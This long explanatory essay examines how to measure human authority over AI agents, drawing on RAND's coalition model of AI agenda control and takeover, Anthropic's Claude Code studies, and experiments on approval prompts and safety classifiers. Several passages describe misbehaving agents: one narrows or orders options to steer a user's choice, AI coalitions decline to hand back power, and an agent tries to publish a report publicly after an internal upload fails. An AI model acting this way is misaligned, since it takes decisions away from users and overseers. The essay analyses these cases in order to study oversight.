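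In AI agenda control, *N* and *W* stay the same, but an AI system replaces *X* with a smaller set of options for the group to choose from. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three. People never learn about the options the AI leaves out, so they don't miss them.

An agent can sometimes determine the outcome just by controlling the order of the votes. Suppose three friends are choosing a holiday city. Ana ranks Lisbon first, then Rome, then Athens. Ben ranks Rome first, then Athens, then Lisbon. Chloe ranks Athens first, then Lisbon, then Rome. By two votes to one, Lisbon beats Rome, Rome beats Athens, and Athens beats Lisbon. If their agent asks them to vote on two cities, and then on the winner and the third city, the city it holds back until last will win, provided they all vote for the city they prefer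 each time. The agent can do this even though all three friends see every option and any two of them are decisive throughout.

### One user, one agent and one platform

The same method can describe a single user. In this example, the decision is whether the agent books a particular room in Lisbon through the user's account on a booking platform. The agent's provider is assumed never to intervene, and the user is assumed to have no time to stop the payment when approval is automatic.

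| Arrangement | Smallest groups that can make the booking happen | Smallest groups that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action; the platform admits all agents | User and agent together | User alone; agent alone |
| Approval is automatic; the platform admits all agents | Agent alone | Agent alone |
| The user approves every action; the platform can refuse agents | User, agent and platform together | Any one of them |
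| Approval is automatic; the platform can refuse agents | Agent and platform together | Agent alone; platform alone |

Automatic approval removes the user from every minimal coalition. She still belongs to half of the decisive coalitions in the second arrangement, because the agent remains decisive when she joins it, but she makes no difference to any of them. Counting the decisive coalitions she belongs to would therefore overstate her power, which is a good reason to look at the minimal ones.

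The size of these groups can mislead too. When the platform gains the power to refuse, a booking that needed two parties' consent needs three. The user gains nothing from this apparent safeguard, and she can no longer send her agent to the platform without its permission. Amazon and Perplexity are in dispute over whether a platform may lawfully turn away an agent that its customer has authorised.

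The count also depends on which decision the researcher chooses. Suppose the decision is whether the user gets the room, and she can book it herself on the platform's website. If she approves every action, she can make or prevent the booking by herself. If approval is automatic and the platform admits agents, either she or the agent can book the room, so the booking is prevented only if both refrain.

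If the user has ten seconds to press a stop button before the agent pays, the agent can no longer force the booking through against her will. The minimal coalition is again the user and the agent together, as when she must click "allow". But if she is asleep, the booking waits under the approval prompt and goes through under the countdown. The minimal coalitions don't reflect this difference because they are defined by the power she has, whether or not she is awake to use it.

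### Steering the outcome without a vote

Suppose the user approves every booking and the platform admits all agents. Four hotels have rooms. From best to worst, she ranks them old town, riverside, station and motorway, and she would take any of them over no room. The agent's training favours the opposite order, because its provider earns the highest commission on the motorway hotel.

If the agent shows the user only the motorway hotel, she approves it. If it has to show two hotels, it offers the station and the motorway, and she takes the station. If it has to show three, she gets the riverside, and she gets the old town only if it has to show all four. Each time, she picks her favourite from the list and could have refused every option. However long the list is, the user and the agent can make the booking together, and either can stop it.

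Suppose the roles are reversed, so that the user names a hotel from the full list and the agent can only book it or refuse. If the provider would rather earn a small commission than none, the user gets the hotel in the old town. The count misses this change, because the coalitions are the same as in the version where she got the hotel by the motorway. They describe the two parties' formal authority, but in this example whoever proposes has the real authority.

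Boudreaux guards against this by setting out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If a user wrote down two or three acceptable hotels before reading her agent's list, a researcher could also compare the two lists.

### One coalition that decides everything

According to Moon and Boudreaux, the model's mathematical structure shows that the erosion of agency has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Its members can settle any choice together, and no group without all of them is decisive for all choices. If the coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator.

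This condition alone doesn't specify whether the members are people or machines. When the user approves every booking and the platform admits all agents, she and her agent form the only minimal coalition that can settle the matter either way. She also has a veto, so she has hardly lost agency. The end state is alarming when the coalition consists of AI systems, as Boudreaux describes it in the RAND interview. An observer therefore needs to know who is in the minimal coalitions as well as how many there are.

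He gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave this state. The AI systems would have to decide to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complex. If "all choices" in the definition includes choices about who decides in future, the AI systems can by definition refuse to hand power back. A user who can revoke her agent's access still has that choice, so she is not in this state, no matter how many bookings the agent makes without asking her.

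Counting coalitions doesn't capture lost skills or high costs. A user may keep the right to dismiss her agent but have forgotten how to manage without it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats what humans can no longer do as more important than what AI systems can do. Its examples include the decline of people's decision-making skills after prolonged use of AI, and it argues that humans can lose control even if no AI gains it.

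The mathematical end state is also not a forecast, because groups would reach it only if they kept moving toward it, and nothing in the definition implies that they will. Social choice theory has a similar gap between a formal result and political life. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining the preferences of two or more people over three or more options can satisfy five plausible conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. One of the five is that nobody is a dictator, so a method that meets the other four must have one. RAND's *Connecting Arrow's Possibility Theorem with Public Choice Theory* (1999) proposed that real political processes all break at least one of Arrow's conditions, and can therefore be stable without a dictator. Institutions that deal with AI may also depart from the formal model, although the 1999 paper was about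 public servants pursuing private goals.

### What its authors want to track

Boudreaux cares most about trends, because each decision to delegate may be reasonable on its own while thousands or millions of them together leave no human deciding anything. The same can happen to one user. Suppose she approves all 20 of her agent's daily actions in January, then adds a standing rule each month that lets three more actions run automatically. After six months she belongs to a minimal coalition for only two of the 20, although she may have had a good reason for every rule.

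He suggests watching how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time and space they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate is the easiest of these to calculate but the hardest to interpret. If a user refuses four of the 200 actions her agent proposes, the rate is 2%. She may have caught every unwanted action, or there may have been ten and she missed at least six. Interpreting the rate therefore requires a separate estimate of how many proposals deserved refusal.

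Time to decide would distinguish the countdown from the approval prompt in the earlier example. It should account for how many requests arrive together, since a user with five minutes for 20 requests has 15 seconds for each. The scope of the agent's authority matters because it can grow while the other two figures stay steady. For example, a user may still override 2% of travel bookings after she lets the same agent buy her groceries and pay her rent.

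Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers build benchmarks for these structural effects, which existing evaluations of capability, safety and alignment do not cover. They also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes domains such as military applications and critical infrastructure. A person who clicks "allow" without reading would satisfy such a minimum, so policymakers would also need some measure of attention. Moon and Boudreaux further recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. A single user could run a roughly equivalent test by booking one trip in ten herself to see whether she still can. Boudreaux says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess each new model's effect on human decision-making.

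Any such audit has to find out who belongs to the coalitions. Ordinary logs may record that the user, the agent and the platform all agreed to a booking, but they seldom show whose refusal would have stopped it. An auditor could find out by having each party withhold consent in turn. With three parties, each class of action has eight combinations of yes and no to test, or 16 if a provider has its own filter. The user can run only a few of these tests herself, because she can't make the platform or the provider refuse.

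## Who makes which decisions in Claude Code sessions

An auditor can test a few classes of action by having each party withhold consent in turn, but can't test the daily work of thousands of people this way. Transcripts of that work are easier to get, at least for the company that provides the agent. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, stops to ask something or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to work out who had decided what in about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

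### Planning and execution

The model lists all the meaningful decisions in a session and sorts them into planning and execution decisions. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run. The model then attributes each decision either to the user or to Claude, the language model behind Claude Code. This gives the user's share of planning decisions and of execution decisions for each session.

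On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

The line between planning and execution decisions is not always clear. Suppose a shop owner asks for a script that merges her monthly sales files and lists every refund above $500. She has decided what to build and set the threshold. Claude chooses the programming language, the layout of the code and how to handle duplicate rows. Handling duplicates looks like execution, but one could reasonably call it planning, because her sales total will be wrong if the script counts them. Reclassifying enough borderline cases would change both percentages.

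Both figures are also averages over sessions, so a session with two decisions counts as much as one with twenty. Suppose a user makes both of the planning decisions in a short session and 8 of the 20 in a long one. Her average share is 70%, but she has made only 10 of the 22 decisions, or 45%. If users tend to hand over a larger share of decisions in long sessions, the 70% average overstates their share of all planning decisions.

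### Actions per prompt

Anthropic's researchers also counted how many actions the agent takes after each user prompt. A typical session has about four turns, each consisting of a prompt and the work that follows. The agent takes around 10 actions per prompt on average, but in about 2% of sessions it averages more than 100, and in about one in 2,300 it averages more than 500.

Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. A user who leaves the planning to Claude therefore has about twice as many actions to review each time it stops.

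A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. Expertise in this sense has little to do with job titles. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

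Part of that gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After the researchers controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

Experts' prompts set off more actions than novices' do, which doesn't necessarily mean that experts keep less authority, because a long run of actions can follow from a thorough instruction as well as from a careless one. The accountant's message settles in advance how the script must treat every transaction, while somebody who types "make it work" leaves all of that to the agent, yet each message may set off 12 actions. The decision shares could distinguish the two users, provided the model attributes to the accountant the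 choices that her rules imply.

Experts also seem better able to recover control when something goes wrong. Among sessions that hit trouble, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing, 19% of those with novice users ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, experts more often know enough to choose for themselves. The evidence is somewhat circular, though, because the expertise rating depends partly on who corrects whom, so users who steer the agent well are more likely to be rated as experts.

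### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how users supervise the agent rather than who makes the decisions. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, and users could switch to full auto-approval. Anthropic has since changed the default to auto mode, where a separate model reviews most actions. The study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

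Anthropic interprets this as a change in the form of oversight. New users who approve each action before it runs rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. In the five roles that Feng and colleagues distinguish, experienced users have moved from approver towards observer, but they do use the off-switch. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

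The same figures could also reflect a decline in oversight. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and under full auto-approval nobody approves the actions in those turns beforehand. Interruptions may have risen only because more sessions ran on auto-approval, not because users became more watchful. Suppose that all interruptions happen in auto-approved sessions, and that these average as many turns as other sessions. New users would then interrupt 25% of their auto-approved turns (5% divided by 20%), and experienced users about 22.5% (9% divided by 40%), even though the overall rate nearly doubled. The assumption is extreme, but it shows why the useful figure is the interruption rate within auto-approved sessions.

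Many interruptions also have little to do with overruling the agent. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

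Anthropic mentions other explanations too. The default setting pushed new users towards approving each action, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. There may also be a selection effect, because people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and some may have trusted it from the start. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much each one changed.

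Within Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people also intervene less when the agent is better, so a drop in interventions is poor evidence of neglect. Like the override rate, the number of interventions means little without the share of unwanted actions that users catch. Researchers can measure that share with an experiment on approval prompts.

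Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It most often stops to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). If a user picks one of three designs that Claude proposed, the June study may credit the decision to her, even though Claude chose the options. If half of the planning decisions credited to users were of this kind, users would have originated only 35% of planning decisions. Recording both who proposed each decision and who accepted it would separate these roles, which Fama and Jensen call initiation and ratification.

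### One deletion among 25 decisions

Suppose a session contains 5 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, and the user makes the average share of each, 70% of planning and 20% of execution. That comes to 3.5 planning decisions and 4 execution decisions, or 30% of the total. This overall share depends heavily on how finely the model divides the work. If it lists 40 execution decisions instead of 20, her share drops to about 26% without any change in what she did.

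A count also gives every decision equal weight. Suppose one of the 20 execution decisions is whether to delete a folder that would cost $760 to recreate, while a mistake in any of the other 24 would cost $10 to fix. The stakes add up to $1,000. The table compares a session in which Claude decides on the deletion with one in which the user does.

| User's share | Claude decides on the deletion | The user decides on the deletion |
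|---|---|---|
| Planning decisions | 70% | 70% |
| Execution decisions | 20% | 20% |
| All decisions, counted equally | 30% | 30% |
| All decisions, weighted by stakes | 7.5% | 82.5% |

Finding a source for the weights is difficult. A language model could supply them, and Anthropic has tried something similar. In the February study, Claude rated the risk of almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on a scale from 1 to 10. The calls came from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2, while responding to fire emergencies and providing fire safety information averaged 3.6. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, but if they were, someone with savings in the account might have given them a higher risk score.

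Anthropic treats these scores as comparative. A 6 is not necessarily twice as risky as a 3, so the scores are unsuitable for adding up. A ten-point scale also understates very large differences in risk. If the deletion scored 10 and everything else 1, the user's weighted share would be 22% in the first session and 49% in the second, a much smaller gap than with the dollar figures.

Under the theory of agency costs, a decision's weight would be the residual loss it could cause the user. A decision she doesn't care about would then have no weight, however technical or important it looked. The shop owner may not care which programming language Claude uses, but she may care a great deal about duplicate rows. Only she can say which decisions matter to her, so researchers would have to ask users about a sample of sessions.

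A simpler method is to report the user's share of irreversible actions separately, without weights. In the API data, about 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same rate held in Claude Code, a session of four turns with 10 actions each would contain about 0.3 irreversible actions, and 400,000 sessions would contain roughly 130,000, which is plenty for a separate estimate. The model would still have to identify these actions, and the transcript may not show whether a deleted folder had a backup.

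Weighting decisions by their importance matters more as the work changes. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software (deploying it, configuring it and monitoring systems) rose from 14% to 21%. A bad deployment can reach customers at once, whereas a bad edit usually stays in a file until somebody tests it. Anthropic also estimates, from the prices of comparable freelance jobs, that the average session's value rose by 27%. Users could therefore have kept 20% of the execution decisions throughout while handing over decisions with greater consequences.

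### Sessions with nobody at the keyboard

The June study covers only interactive sessions in the command line, on the Claude website and in the desktop app. Anthropic excluded use through other companies' code editors and software development kits, as well as "headless" runs, in which a user gives a single prompt and the agent works without further conversation. Much of this excluded use is automated, with Claude Code running inside another program, and even when a user is present, the researchers can't see the whole session. Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity.

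Excluding headless runs probably makes users' overall share of decisions look higher than it is. In a headless run, users can decide only what they put in the prompt or set up beforehand. Suppose a third of all sessions were headless, and users made 40% of the planning decisions and 5% of the execution decisions in them. Users' shares across all sessions would then be 60% and 15%, instead of the 70% and 20% for interactive sessions alone. If headless runs later grew to half of all sessions, the overall shares would fall to 55% and 12.5%, but a study of interactive sessions would not show the decline because the figures for those sessions would stay the same.

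The API data in the February study gives a partial view of this other activity. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic regards these estimates as upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes found human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved. However, the estimates may miss reviews that a customer's staff carry out later in a system Anthropic cannot observe. Because the sample counts tool calls rather than tasks, agents that take many steps also have more influence on the result.

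### Anthropic's model as judge

The classifiers in the June study ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one of Anthropic's models judged how much Anthropic's product had decided. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since finding that people set the direction while the agent does the work helps Anthropic sell a product that has to seem both safe and useful. This doesn't make the finding wrong, and Anthropic volunteers several facts that weaken its own figures, including the overestimates of human involvement. But nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis on the same sessions, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's own researchers don't read individual transcripts.

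Anthropic compared some classifications with data that the software records automatically. Code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports the labels for the kind of work, but not those for who decided on the change. For the classifiers in general, Anthropic states in the main text that they agree with a strong reference model "on the majority of sessions", which could mean 51% or 95%. Both models may also miss the same decisions. If Claude makes a choice without mentioning it, a second model that reads the transcript may not list it as a decision, and the user's share of decisions will then be too high.

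Small classifier errors matter most for the execution figure. If the classifier wrongly attributed one in ten of Claude's decisions to users, a measured planning share of 70% would mean a true share of about 67%, but a measured execution share of 20% would mean a true share of about 11%. The February study found errors in this direction when Claude judged human involvement in API calls, although that was a different task with different instructions.

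Outside researchers have begun to study Anthropic's data, with restrictions. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups wrote their own questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations each. A group at Stanford University found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and that over half involved delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The first result resembles the 70% figure for planning, but it is a share of conversations, not decisions, and the conversations were ordinary chats on the Claude website. Claude also made the judgments in both studies, so the similarity is weaker support for the 70% figure than it looks.

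METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used the pilot to study how much time Claude Code saves, though the work is unfinished. METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. Attributions of decisions need a similar check against something other than a model's opinion.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to judge every conversation will do so even when it has little to go on, and recommends giving it a way to decline. A model that attributes decisions to the user or the agent could likewise be given a label for joint or unclear decisions. If it used that label for 30% of planning decisions, readers would know that the division between user and agent was much less certain than two percentages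 alone would suggest.

Public transcripts would allow a more independent test. Anthropic has published the full text of its classifiers and took many of its illustrative examples from SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding-agent sessions. A research group could apply Anthropic's instructions to SWE-chat with Claude and with another company's model, and have people label the same sessions by hand. People who share their transcripts may not be typical users, but that matters less for testing a classifier than for estimating an average. Anthropic also cites outside work on agentic coding by Sarkar (2026), who studied sessions in the code editor Cursor, and by Baumann and colleagues (2026), who studied publicly available sessions.

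Anthropic cautions that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. But four turns, at the average of 2,400 words of output each, come to about 10,000 words, which a programmer could read in under an hour. One person could label a hundred such sessions in a few weeks. Two people should label each session separately, because they will sometimes disagree about who made a decision, and their rate of disagreement limits how precisely the users' share of decisions can be measured. If they disagreed on a fifth of the decisions, a fall in the users' share of planning decisions from 70% to 65% would be hard to interpret.

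## How often users stop a dangerous action when asked for permission

A transcript can show who made a decision, but it seldom shows whether the user would have stopped a dangerous action, because few sessions contain a dangerous request. An experimenter can plant such a request and record the user's answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, reports such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A week later, Anthropic changed how Claude Code gets permission to act.

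Anthropic hired the testers through a research firm for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested the same commands on its classifier, the separate model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode and blocks those it classifies as too risky before they run.

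The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
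| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed level. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of answering many prompts.

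Because each tester saw only one planted command, we also can't tell how the 13.6% refusal rate is spread across testers. About one in seven might read every prompt and nearly always refuse a dangerous command, which would mean that a minority of users have a lot of real authority and the rest have almost none. Or every tester might refuse about one time in seven. Planting several commands in each session would help to settle this, although some testers would probably notice.

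### What the user's veto adds

In the experiment, the classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, about 5%. If a user reviewed everything the classifier let through and caught dangerous commands at the same rate, her veto would raise the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused 13.6% of the whole set. At that rate, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 commands. They probably refused fewer because commands that get past the classifier also tend to look acceptable to people. Multiplying the miss rates of the two checks therefore overestimates their combined protection.

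The testers' block rate can also stand in for the unknown *c* in the earlier example of a user whose agent takes 20 actions a day:

10 + 40(1 − 0.136) = 44.56 dollars

If she checks nothing, she loses $40 a day, so full review leaves her $4.56 a day worse off. The example's other values are invented, however, and changing them could reverse the result. It assumes each check takes her a minute, and the testers may have spent much less. At a block rate of 13.6%, review saves her money if each check takes less than about 33 seconds, or if the day's one unwanted action costs more than about $74. At a 5% block rate, each check would have to take less than 12 seconds.

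On the same figures, she would lose about $4.41 a day using the classifier alone. Reviewing every action as well would cost her another $10 and reduce those losses by 23 cents.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts in ordinary use, and thinks this suggests many of them click by reflex. That may be true, but careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were fine. Like the override rate, the approval rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many requests should have been refused. The experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters know which request was dangerous.

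Late in a session, testers refused about 5% of clearly dangerous commands, not much more than the 3% of all requests that users refuse in the field. If the testers refused ordinary requests at a similar rate, they could hardly tell a dangerous command from a routine one by that stage. Anthropic doesn't report the testers' refusal rate for ordinary requests, which would be useful to know.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate in March 2026, so the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3% in under five months. As with the drop in interventions among Anthropic's staff, a better agent or less careful users could equally explain this. The mix of people who still saw prompts may also have changed.

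Users say no much more often when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of those rejections may only be requests for a revision, but users clearly don't approve everything Claude Code proposes. A plan describes what the agent is going to do, and users usually have an opinion about that, whereas many approval prompts show a line of code whose effect they would have to work out. This difference fits the earlier finding that users make most planning decisions and few execution decisions.

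Users start 25% of interactive sessions with approval prompts switched off, which fits the earlier evidence that experienced users rely more on automatic approval. If prompts led users to block 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other 75% of sessions, and users blocked none in the sessions without prompts, they would block about 10% overall.

### Testers with nothing to lose

The testers had little reason to be careful because they weren't working in their own projects and had no files at risk. Their 13.6% may therefore understate how often people block dangerous commands at work. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, which would raise the figure, unless the testers assumed the evaluation was about their coding and hurried past the prompts. It is hard to say which effect is larger. If people at work blocked dangerous commands twice as often as the testers did,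 they would block about 27%, just over the 25% at which review breaks even in the cost example. The classifier would still block more than three times as many.

The planted commands may have made the classifier look better than it is, because they had nothing to do with the user's task. Real overreach tends to come from the task, as when a user asks the agent to tidy up and it deletes more than she meant. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overreaching actions from its own employees' sessions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number" and wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

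The March test cannot be used to compare the classifier with people. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had already caught some of them.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic examples designed to make it fail. The classifier's miss rate on these examples fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for real work.

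Anthropic also had a product to launch. It designed the comparison, chose what counted as dangerous, and published the result a week before the new default took effect. In the same article, it advertises that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes that someone reviews before they are added to a project). Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the experiment. But a modest bias could not explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

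Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and some may choose manual approval because the work is delicate. The comparison also depends on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. For example, if they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include about 6 with such harm in manual mode and 7 in auto mode, so auto mode would have no advantage.

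In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He notes that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in what they read. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach any data or tools that could do harm. In the cost example, that would reduce the $40 loss without changing *c*, so it would help both attentive and inattentive users.

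### Habituation outside the experiment

People reviewing agents' work on real projects also approve more often with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews written over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. From the first tenth to the last tenth, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

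In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents also weren't submitting smaller changes that were easier to approve. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the evidence best, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. I'd expect some of that link even without habituation, since reviewers have less to say about code they're happy with.

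They had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. If it improved during 2025, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The same doubt applies to the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous requests are and then sees 50 harmless ones should estimate a 1 in 52 chance that the next is dangerous. Paying less attention is then reasonable if a mistake would do little harm, but not if it could wipe out a database.

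Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers read the prompts either. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

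Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 76.6% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 86.4% of Anthropic's testers who approved a clearly dangerous command, although the testers were different people in a different setting, and people tend to overrate their own vigilance.

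Users sometimes can't catch a dangerous action even if they pay attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the permission prompt didn't give enough information, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A user who reads such a prompt carefully may still not know what she is approving, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms means she has the right to decide but lacks the knowledge to use it.

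### Who decides what reaches the user

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. Business customers on other plans initially had to opt in, but Claude Code's documentation (*Choose a permission mode*) now lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

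Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature in March as a mode in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, the smallest group that can make a reviewed action happen used to be the user and the agent. It is now the agent and the classifier, and Anthropic supplies both. The user keeps the formal authority to take the decisions back, because she can still interrupt and can switch back to manual approval at any time.

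The experiment suggests that a user who switches from manual approval to auto mode loses less authority than it might seem. Testers vetoed 143 commands, and the classifier would have stopped 137 of those anyway. Under manual approval, the agent already held most of the real authority over dangerous commands, because testers let 86% of them through. For these commands, auto mode mainly moves real authority from the agent to Anthropic's classifier.

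The user can still tell the classifier which services to trust, add kinds of action to block and make exceptions. She can also write rules that forbid an action in every mode or always require her approval. But Anthropic writes the fixed instructions for how the classifier interprets an action and decides whether the user authorised it. In auto mode, Anthropic also sets aside permissions she has granted if it considers them too broad. An employer can also set a policy for its users, which *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes as the one layer of control they cannot remove.

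Most of the classifier's refusals go back to the agent, which tries another approach or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier can still give users more say than they had before. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website. The classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A user on her sixtieth permission prompt might well have approved it.

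The classifier can also block actions the user wants. In March it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is real overreach. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would then correctly block about 8 and wrongly block about 40. If the user were shown only those 48, she would have far fewer requests to read, and about one in six would be real overreach instead of one in 1,000. She might pay more attention, and she could overrule the classifier's mistakes. If the agent instead finds another route without telling her, she can't review the blocked action or overrule the classifier.

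A provider could therefore report how many blocked actions reach users and how often users reverse the classifier's decision. Anthropic gives a similar figure for its customer Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier has a practical effect, but it doesn't show how many of those blocks the users would have agreed with.

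The experiment used commands that almost anybody would want to stop, so it tested protection from harm more than control over the agent. Many decisions matter to some users and not to others, such as whether to overwrite last year's spreadsheet or send a client a draft the user hasn't read. Wu and colleagues found that 57% of developers want an agent to pause when their instructions are ambiguous. An experimenter could ask testers to write down a few such preferences and then insert an action that violates one of them. People might do much better on that test than on Anthropic's, and a classifier that didn't know their preferences would probably do worse.

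## Rules set in advance compared with approval of each action

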